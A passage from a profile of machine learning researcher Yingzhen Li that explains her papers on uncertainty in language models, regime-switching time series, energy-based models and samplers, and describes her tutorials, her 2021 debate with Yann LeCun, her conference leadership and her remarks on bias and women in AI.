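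With a Bayesian neural network, one can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by drawing many values of θ. The average uncertainty of the individual predictions is aleatoric, and the disagreement between them is epistemic. A language model has no such θ to draw. But if its predictions do not depend on the order of the examples, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that they are equivalent to those of some Bayesian model, even though nobody can write that model down.

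Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, found a way to separate the two kinds without θ. Write D for the examples in the prompt, x* for the new question and y* for its answer. The method makes up an extra question Z, has the model predict possible answers U to it, and adds each question-and-answer pair to the prompt. It then measures how much uncertainty about y* remains on average:

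V_a = E_p(U | Z, D)[ H[p(y* | x*, U, Z, D)] ]

H is the entropy of the prediction. On average, one more answer cannot reduce H by more than knowing θ exactly would, so V_a is never less than the true aleatoric uncertainty. This holds for any Z, so the method tries many and keeps the one with the lowest V_a. Subtracting V_a from the total uncertainty gives a lower bound on the epistemic part.

The bound can be loose. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and both are equally likely. The total uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit, of which 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic. After one imagined toss, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.68 bits, so the method would give an epistemic uncertainty of only 0.32. With two imagined tosses, it would give 0.41. Jayasekera and colleagues used a single extra question to keep the search manageable. Their method therefore tends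 to understate epistemic uncertainty, an error in the same direction as the overconfidence of ordinary variational inference.

#### Making a language model more Bayesian

The theory assumes that the order of the examples does not matter, but in real language models it does. Jayasekera and colleagues shuffled the examples several times and averaged the predictions. In a Bayesian model, imagined data cannot change the prediction on average. In the coin example, an imagined head raises the probability of heads to 0.82 and an imagined tail lowers it to 0.18, which still averages 0.5. The researchers therefore discarded any extra question that shifted the language model's average prediction too far, as measured by the KL divergence.

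Small variations on x* worked well as extra questions. For questions in ordinary language, a second language model produced these variations by rephrasing x*. Repeating x* exactly gave the lowest V_a but also shifted the average prediction more.

The results on artificial data were largely as expected. Epistemic uncertainty was low near the examples and fell as Jayasekera and colleagues added more examples, while aleatoric uncertainty was highest at the boundary between classes.

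#### Tests on decisions and unfamiliar questions

A more demanding test was a game with five buttons. One button pays out with probability p + 0.1 and the others with probability p − 0.1, and an algorithm has to find the best one by trial and error. At each turn, it presses the button with the highest estimated reward plus α times its uncertainty. Here α only controls how much the algorithm explores and is unrelated to alpha-divergences. Jayasekera and colleagues took the estimates from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight language model, and compared total variance with epistemic variance as the measure of uncertainty.

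Total variance can make the algorithm choose the wrong button even when it has the exact payout probabilities. With p = 0.7, the best button pays out 80% of the time and has a variance of 0.16, while the others pay out 60% of the time and have a variance of 0.24. At α = 5, the best button scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and the others score 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, so the algorithm would keep pressing the wrong buttons because their payouts vary more.

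The table gives the average reward lost per turn, where 0.2 means always pressing a wrong button. The worst-case columns cover the worst 30% of runs.

| p | α | Average loss, total variance | Average loss, epistemic variance | Worst-case loss, total variance | Worst-case loss, epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.196 | 0.147 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.124 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
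| 0.6 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.198 | 0.149 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.199 | 0.140 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.076 | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.092 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.151 | 0.092 | 0.195 | 0.135 |

Epistemic variance did better than total variance in the worst case in all six settings, and on average in four. Total variance almost never found the best button in its worst runs. The average of 0.035 looks doubtful, though, since a loss of 0.198 in 30% of runs would alone bring it to 0.059. The language model also helped less than one might hope. UCB1, a textbook algorithm that uses no language model, had a better worst case than the epistemic version in five of the six settings, losing 0.094 on average and between 0.122 and 0.128 in the worst case.

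Results on spotting unfamiliar questions were weaker. Jayasekera and colleagues put 15 examples from one question-answering dataset in the prompt and tested whether uncertainty was higher for questions from another. Each method's score was the chance that an unfamiliar question gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty beat total uncertainty in four of six pairings. For example, it scored 0.780 against 0.712 when the prompt came from HotpotQA and the unfamiliar questions from BoolQA. But it did worse than guessing in three pairings. When the prompt came from PubMedQA, a biomedical dataset, it scored 0.471 on the BoolQA questions, against 0.679 for total uncertainty.

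Jayasekera and colleagues acknowledge that passing their checks is necessary for Bayesian behaviour but does not guarantee it, and that other researchers have seen such behaviour break down over long sequences of predictions. The method also handles only numbers and small sets of possible answers. Jayasekera and colleagues left free text, where two differently worded answers may mean the same thing, to future work.

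### Recovering hidden regimes in time series

Balsells Rodas's work with Li concerns whether we can trust what a model appears to reveal about the data. Many time series switch between regimes, such as the steps of a dance. In a switching dynamical system, a hidden switch s_t selects one of K regimes at each time t. The regime determines how a hidden continuous state z_t changes, and a fixed function turns z_t into the observation x_t, such as a frame of video.

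Such a model is identifiable if any two versions that give the same distribution of observations must also have the same hidden structure, apart from harmless differences. Otherwise, two versions can fit the data equally well but imply contradictory regimes, and no amount of extra data will show which is right.

Which differences count as harmless depends on the theorem. Identifiability "up to affine transformations" allows a change of units, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, but also allows hidden quantities to be mixed, so a model might recover the sum and difference of two quantities instead of the quantities themselves. Identifiability "up to permutation and scaling" rules out mixing, so each recovered quantity corresponds to a single hidden quantity.

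In *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (2024), Balsells Rodas, Wang and Li proved the affine version for nonlinear movement with Gaussian noise, without needing to know K. They assumed that the switch does not depend on z_t and that the function from z_t to x_t is piecewise linear, as in a network whose activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to regimes that depend on several past steps and strengthened the result to identifiability up to permutation and scaling. It also gave conditions for recovering which hidden quantities influence which in each regime, and applied the method to brain activity, financial and climate data.

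The assumption about the switch is restrictive. A bouncing ball changes direction when it reaches a wall, so the timing depends on its position, and fixed switching probabilities cannot represent this. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, let the switch depend on the previous hidden state and replaced the piecewise linear function with any invertible one. The first part of their proof works as follows when K is known:

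1. Hold the current observation fixed. The prediction for the next observation is a weighted average of the K regimes' predictions, and the weights depend on the earlier history.
2. Find K histories that end at this observation, each of which makes a different regime more than 50% likely. They give K equations that one can solve for the regimes' separate predictions.
3. Use differences in the regimes' variances to show that two models with the same observations have the same regimes, possibly numbered differently.
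4. Use one regime whose average movement responds to every direction of the hidden state to match the two models' hidden states, up to an affine transformation.

The second step requires regimes that tend to persist and that predict clearly different movements. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues give an example with three regimes, in which the hidden state moves on average from z to cos(z), cos(z + π/2) or cos(z + π), with variance 0.1. If the state was 0 and is now 1, the three regimes predicted 1, 0 and −1, so the move is about 148 times as likely under cos(z) as under cos(z + π/2), the next most likely regime. Other starting points identify the other two regimes just as clearly. Even if each regime is only slightly more likely to persist than to change, their condition guarantees that the correct regime has a probability of about 97%. If the state is now 0.5, the move is at most about twice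 as likely under one of the regimes as under the more likely of the other two, whatever the previous state was. The condition would then guarantee the correct regime a probability of only about 49% even if regimes never changed, so the proof needs a longer history.

Balsells-Rodas and colleagues admit that these conditions are harder to interpret than their others. When K, the number of regimes, is unknown, their theorem also requires the switching probabilities to vary smoothly with the hidden state. These probabilities change suddenly when a ball hits a wall, so the theorem covers that case only if K is known.

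Their training method, ΩSDS, departs from Li's earlier work because it needs no approximate inference. Earlier methods mostly trained these models as variational auto-encoders, and the gap between the variational lower bound and the likelihood can prevent them from recovering the true structure. In ΩSDS, the invertible function takes the hidden state and some noise, which together have as many dimensions as the observation. Each x_t therefore corresponds to exactly one z_t, and only the switches remain unknown. The switches have K possibilities at each step, and a standard recursion sums over them exactly. On artificial data, ΩSDS separated the hidden quantities better than methods based on variational auto-encoders. It also forecast well on physical systems and videos of dancing.

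### Generative models and samplers

An energy-based model assigns each possible x an energy E(x) and a probability of exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible x. Z is usually as hard to compute as the evidence in Bayes' rule, so the exact likelihood is usually unavailable. In *Energy Discrepancies* (2023), Tobias Schröder, Ou, Li and colleagues trained these models by comparing the energies of real data with those of randomly altered copies, so that Z cancels.

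Drawing samples from such a distribution is a separate problem, and it is harder when x consists of discrete symbols because there is no gradient to follow. In *Discrete Neural Flow Samplers with Locally Equivariant Transformer*, Ou, Zhang and Li (2025) trained a network to sample in this discrete case. Their sampler starts from a distribution that is easy to sample and makes random jumps between states. The network sets the jump rates so that the distribution gradually turns into the desired one.

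For a single on/off variable, one can work out the rates by hand. Suppose the probability of "on" should rise steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over one unit of time. Probability must then flow from "off" to "on" at a rate of 0.4. At the start, half the samples are off, so each must jump at a rate of 0.8. By the end only a tenth are off, and the rate has to be 4. In general, if p̃_t is the desired distribution at time t without its normalising constant Z_t, the rates have to satisfy

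∂_t log p̃_t(x) − ∂_t log Z_t = Σ_y R_t(x, y) p̃_t(y) / p̃_t(x)

R_t(x, y) is the rate of jumping from y to x, and R_t(x, x) is minus the total rate of leaving x. The unknown constant appears only in ∂_t log Z_t, which is the same for every x and which Ou and colleagues estimate from samples. Evaluating the sum would normally take a separate pass through the network for every state one change away from x, so they designed their transformer to compute all the necessary rates in a single pass.

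Ou, Si, Li and colleagues returned to the choice of divergence in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, a paper on adjusting a trained diffusion model to favour outputs that score well on some measure. They minimise the variance of log(p̃/q) instead of the usual KL divergence. Here q is the model's distribution and p̃ is the desired one without its normalising constant. The variance is zero exactly when q matches the target, because the ratio is then the same everywhere. As with the Rényi bound, the unknown constant drops out.

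### Current research aims

Idle described Li's aim in 2023 as building reliable machine learning systems by combining Bayesian statistics with deep learning. Her ScholarLink profile is more specific, and although it gets basic facts about her wrong, its account of her interests fits her recent papers. It lists two main interests. The first is trustworthy machine learning, which includes uncertainty quantification, robustness, explanation, decision-making, continual learning and model editing. The second is generative modelling, particularly of sequences.

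Li has worked on decision-making since her time at Microsoft, and dblp lists reinforcement learning papers she co-wrote in 2019 and 2020. Her recent work in this area uses language models. Besides the button experiments, she apparently co-wrote *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2025). The paper's method stores a language model's past actions with estimates of how well they turned out, judges new actions by looking up similar ones, and uses the record to improve the model's first guesses. So far it works only in text-based tasks where one can list all possible actions.

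## Conference roles, recognition and public views on reliable AI

Li has also spent much of her career teaching approximate inference to other researchers and running meetings on it. From 2020 to 2023 she co-organised the Symposium on Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference (AABI), an annual meeting for people who work on variational methods and sampling. The fifth symposium, held in Honolulu in July 2023, invited papers linking Bayesian inference to subjects such as reinforcement learning, causal inference and differential privacy (AABI, 2023). By 2025 she was on the advisory committee with Vincent Fortuin and Stephan Mandt (AABI, *7th Symposium on Advances of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, 2025).

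### The NeurIPS 2020 tutorial

On 7 December 2020, while still at Microsoft, Li gave a two-and-a-half-hour tutorial with Zhang at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. According to China Daily, Li was one of the first Chinese scholars to give a tutorial there.

Li and Zhang, in *Advances in Approximate Inference*, started by writing the main problems of Bayesian computation as a single integral:

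∫ F(θ) π(θ) dθ

Here π is a distribution over the unknowns, usually the posterior, and F is the quantity to average. If F is the prediction of a network with weights θ, the integral is the Bayesian prediction. If θ represents the settings of a weather simulator and π is their posterior given past weather records, the integral is tomorrow's forecast. Approximate inference replaces π with a simpler distribution q.

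In their tutorial, Li and Zhang organised approximate inference around two choices, the family that the approximate distribution q belongs to and the objective used to fit it. Li has worked on both, changing the objective with her Rényi bound and the family with her wild approximations. Most of the other advances in the tutorial make the fitting computationally practical.

Gradient estimation is a good example. An optimiser has to estimate from samples how the average of a function F over q changes as q changes. Suppose q is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1, and F(θ) is θ². The correct gradient with respect to μ is 2μ. REINFORCE estimates it by averaging θ²(θ − μ) over the samples. The "reparameterisation trick" writes each sample as μ + ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and averages 2(μ + ε).

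Both estimators are right on average, but at μ = 1 a single sample has a variance of 30 with REINFORCE and only 4 with reparameterisation. REINFORCE therefore needs 7.5 times as many samples for the same precision. Subtracting a constant from θ² before multiplying leaves the average unchanged, and the best constant, which is 4 here, cuts the variance of REINFORCE to 14. Researchers still use REINFORCE because it works when θ is discrete and reparameterisation is unavailable.

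In the last part of the tutorial, Li and Zhang discussed why deep learning needs uncertainty. GPT-3, a language model released that year, has about 175 billion parameters. With so many, very different settings can fit the same training data but give different predictions on new inputs. If the approximate posterior q is too narrow, networks drawn from it all give the same wrong answer to a strange input, and if it is too wide, they lose accuracy on ordinary ones. Li and Zhang cited Li's 2020 expressiveness result and said that the uncorrelated Gaussian has a proven limitation in shallow networks and still fails in some deep ones.

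They also showed how uncertainty can guide the collection of information. Given an incomplete patient record, a method by Chao Ma and colleagues picks the question whose answer is expected to change the prediction most, measured by the average KL divergence of the new prediction from the old one. If a patient has a 50% chance of some condition, a test that would move this to either 80% or 20% scores 0.28 bits, while one that would move it to 60% or 40% scores only 0.03.

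### The panel with Yann LeCun

In May 2021, Li debated the value of probability with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate then at Facebook and New York University, at a workshop on energy-based models at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The programme, ICLR's *Energy Based Models* (2021), lists an hour-long panel on "Probabilistic vs. Non-Probabilistic Approaches to EBMs", which also included Will Grathwohl. LeCun and Li had each given a talk just before it.

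The dispute is over whether to turn a model's energies, which should be low for realistic data, into probabilities at all, since that brings in the constant Z. LeCun (2021), in *Energy-Based Learning*, a seminar at Harvard eleven days after the panel, argued against doing so. The standard probabilistic method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the network's parameters using the gradient

∇E(x) − E_p[∇E(x′)]

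where x is a data point and x′ is a sample from the model's own distribution p. Following this gradient downhill lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the model's samples. The average over p is intractable, so training needs slow sampling methods.

LeCun also objected that when the data occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs, maximum likelihood pushes the model towards an infinitely deep and narrow canyon in the energy there. Suppose all the data lie exactly on a line in a plane, and the model's probability falls off on either side as a Gaussian with standard deviation s. Every tenfold cut in s raises the log-likelihood of each data point by 2.3, without limit. At a distance of 0.01 from the line, the energy is 0.5 higher than on the line when s is 0.01, but 5,000 higher when s is 0.0001. An optimiser searching for low-energy points on such a steep surface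 has to take tiny steps to avoid overshooting.

Engineers therefore have to add a penalty that keeps the energy smooth. LeCun pointed out that this is equivalent to adding a prior, and asked, "But then, why use a probabilistic model?" LeCun (2022) repeated the argument the following year. His alternatives include raising the energy of wrong answers only until it exceeds that of the right answer by a set margin, and limiting how much of the space can have low energy.

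Li and Zhang's tutorial had given the main argument for probability five months earlier: people need it to make decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a model gives two possible diagnoses energies of 1 and 3. These energies rank the diagnoses but do not determine their probabilities, which are proportional to exp(−βE), where the scale β could be anything. The second diagnosis has a probability of 12% if β is 1 and 45% if β is 0.1. If missing it would be five times as harmful as treating it needlessly, a doctor should treat it whenever its probability is above one in six, so the right decision depends on β. Maximum likelihood sets the scale by fitting the probabilities to how often each outcome occurs.

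These arguments conflict less than one might expect in a debate. LeCun's argument is strongest for images and video, and he said in the same seminar that uncertainty is easy to represent when the possible answers form a discrete set, such as words. Possible diagnoses also form a discrete set. His list of methods that limit the low-energy region included variational auto-encoders and score matching, both of which Li has worked on. She told China Daily that there was "no clear winner" and that the discussion showed both the benefits of probability and the challenges it faces.

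### Conference leadership and later teaching

Li's organising work grew after she moved to Imperial. In 2023 she co-wrote the report of a seminar on deep generative models at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Her largest role has been at AISTATS, an annual conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. According to her biography on the AISTATS site, she was a programme chair in 2024 and regularly serves as an area chair for ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. She edited the proceedings of that year's AISTATS meeting in Valencia, PMLR's *Volume 238* (2024), with Mandt and Sanjoy Dasgupta.

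*Artificial Intelligence and Statistics 2025 Organizing Committee* (2025) lists Li and Mandt as the general chairs of AISTATS 2025. They and the two programme chairs edited the proceedings of the meeting in Thailand, PMLR's *Volume 258* (2025). Li was also one of four editors of PMLR's *Volume 300* (2026), from the May 2026 meeting in Morocco. If the editors were again the general and programme chairs, she probably helped to lead that conference too.

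ICML's *Yingzhen Li (Imperial College London)* (2024) lists an invited talk by Li at a workshop on probabilistic inference and generative modelling. In 2025, she and Diana Cai of the Flatiron Institute taught "Modern Approximate Inference: Variational Methods and Beyond" at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

The abstract in AUAI's *Tutorials* suggests how the field had changed since 2020. Li and Zhang had listed combining variational methods with sampling as a future direction, while Cai and Li credited such hybrids with much of the past decade's progress. Cai and Li also covered three topics that have become prominent in generative modelling: flows, which turn a simple distribution into a complicated one through invertible steps; score-based methods, which use the gradient of the log density; and diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data.

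### Recognition

In 2023, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) selected Li for its New Faculty Highlights, which recognises early promise rather than a particular result. According to Idle, the programme is for researchers who have recently started faculty jobs or equivalent posts in industry. Each selected researcher gives a 30-minute survey of their work and is invited to write for *AI Magazine*.

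Li became a Turing Fellow in March 2024. That month, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, appointed 51 new fellows for two-year terms, according to STAI CDT's *Dr Elizabeth Black and Dr Yali Du are appointed Turing Fellows* (2024). Li's term would have ended around the start of March 2026, unless the institute extended it.

### The case for Bayesian deep learning

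In her AAAI talk, *Robust and Adaptive Deep Learning via Bayesian Principles*, Li (2023) said that to succeed in fields such as healthcare and finance, deep learning models must be robust and adaptive as well as accurate, because real-world conditions can differ drastically from those in training. She argued that Bayesian principles help with both robustness and adaptation, since uncertainty estimates can flag unfamiliar inputs and a posterior can carry old knowledge into new tasks. She added that engineers need ways to repair models on demand because nobody can foresee every failure.

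Her published summary states its claims more confidently than the papers behind it. She wrote that variational continual learning avoids catastrophic forgetting "in a fully automatic way", but its best results relied on stored examples from earlier tasks. She also said that alpha-divergences can make Bayesian neural networks better at resisting and detecting adversarial attacks, although she and Gal had warned in 2017 that uncertainty might not rise under more realistic attacks. She left out the expressiveness result that she had included in the 2020 tutorial. Someone choosing a method for a hospital would need these caveats, though a short survey has little room for them.

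dblp lists Li as one of 25 authors of *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, published at ICML in 2024 with Theodore Papamarkou as first author. The preprint had a milder title, without the words "is Needed". With so many authors, the paper is poor evidence of what Li herself thinks on any particular point. Her own claim at AAAI was narrower. She presented Bayesian principles as a way to make models reliable, especially in high-risk fields, and did not say that large-scale AI in general needs them.

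#### Cost, priors and ensembles

An obvious objection to Bayesian deep learning at this scale is the memory and computation it requires. An uncorrelated Gaussian stores a mean and a variance for every weight, so a model the size of GPT-3 would need 350 billion numbers instead of 175 billion. Averaging the predictions of ten sampled networks would also take ten times as much computation for each answer. In 2021, Li and her co-authors Hippolyt Ritter, Martin Kukla and Zhang published a more compact way to represent uncertainty about weights. Her group's later method for language models needs no distribution over weights, but it queries the model many times for each question.

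Priors are also hard to justify. Nobody has an opinion about the value of a single weight deep inside a network, and the example prior in Li and Zhang's tutorial was a Gaussian centred on zero. Even the exact posterior can mislead if the prior or the model is wrong, which they listed as a problem for future research. One response is to judge a prior by the functions it implies, which people can plot and inspect. In 2019, Ma, Li and Hernández-Lobato took a related approach with variational implicit processes, which perform inference over functions instead of weights.

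Critics can also point to the simpler method of training the same network several times from different random starting points and measuring how much the copies disagree. This requires neither a choice of q nor an explicit prior. But ten copies need ten training runs, so for the largest models this method takes a lot of compute too. It also produces the same kind of output as a Bayesian neural network, so experiments are needed to determine which is better.

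Li helped to set up comparisons of approximate inference methods. With nine others, she wrote *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning*, a paper on a competition at NeurIPS in 2021. Her co-authors included Andrew Foong and Sebastian Farquhar, although their groups had reached different conclusions about the uncorrelated Gaussian a year earlier.

### Bias, participation and national strengths

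In an October 2025 interview with China Daily, Li described another way AI can be unreliable. She said an image generator asked for a doctor or a CEO will usually draw a man, while one asked for a nurse or a teacher will probably draw a woman. She blamed bias in the underlying data.

Better calibration would not solve this problem, because if 80% of the doctors in the training pictures are men, a perfectly calibrated generator will draw doctors as men 80% of the time. Somebody has to decide that the pictures should be different, and Li wants more women to be making such decisions. "We need women not just as users, but as creators of AI," she said. She also argued that developers cannot build fair or empathetic systems unless the data include women's experiences. Her example supports the point about data more directly than the point about creators, since a team of men could also rebalance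 a dataset, though they might be slower to notice the need.

She had spoken the month before at the UK Women in AI Summit, organised by the China-Britain Artificial Intelligence Association. By then, women held about 30% of the professorships in her department, clearly more than when she arrived, but only one of her PhD students was a woman. The department's female professors review each other's grant proposals and hold mock interviews. Li said she had often needed very objective evidence to persuade male colleagues, so she relied on clear visualisations, peer-reviewed studies and extra experiments in disagreements over research.

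Li also said that China was leading AI research in some applied areas, such as fine-tuning image generators, while Europe still had an edge in "exploring bold ideas", and that the two could complement each other. She gave no figures, but she has some first-hand knowledge because she regularly exchanges ideas with Chinese researchers on visits home.
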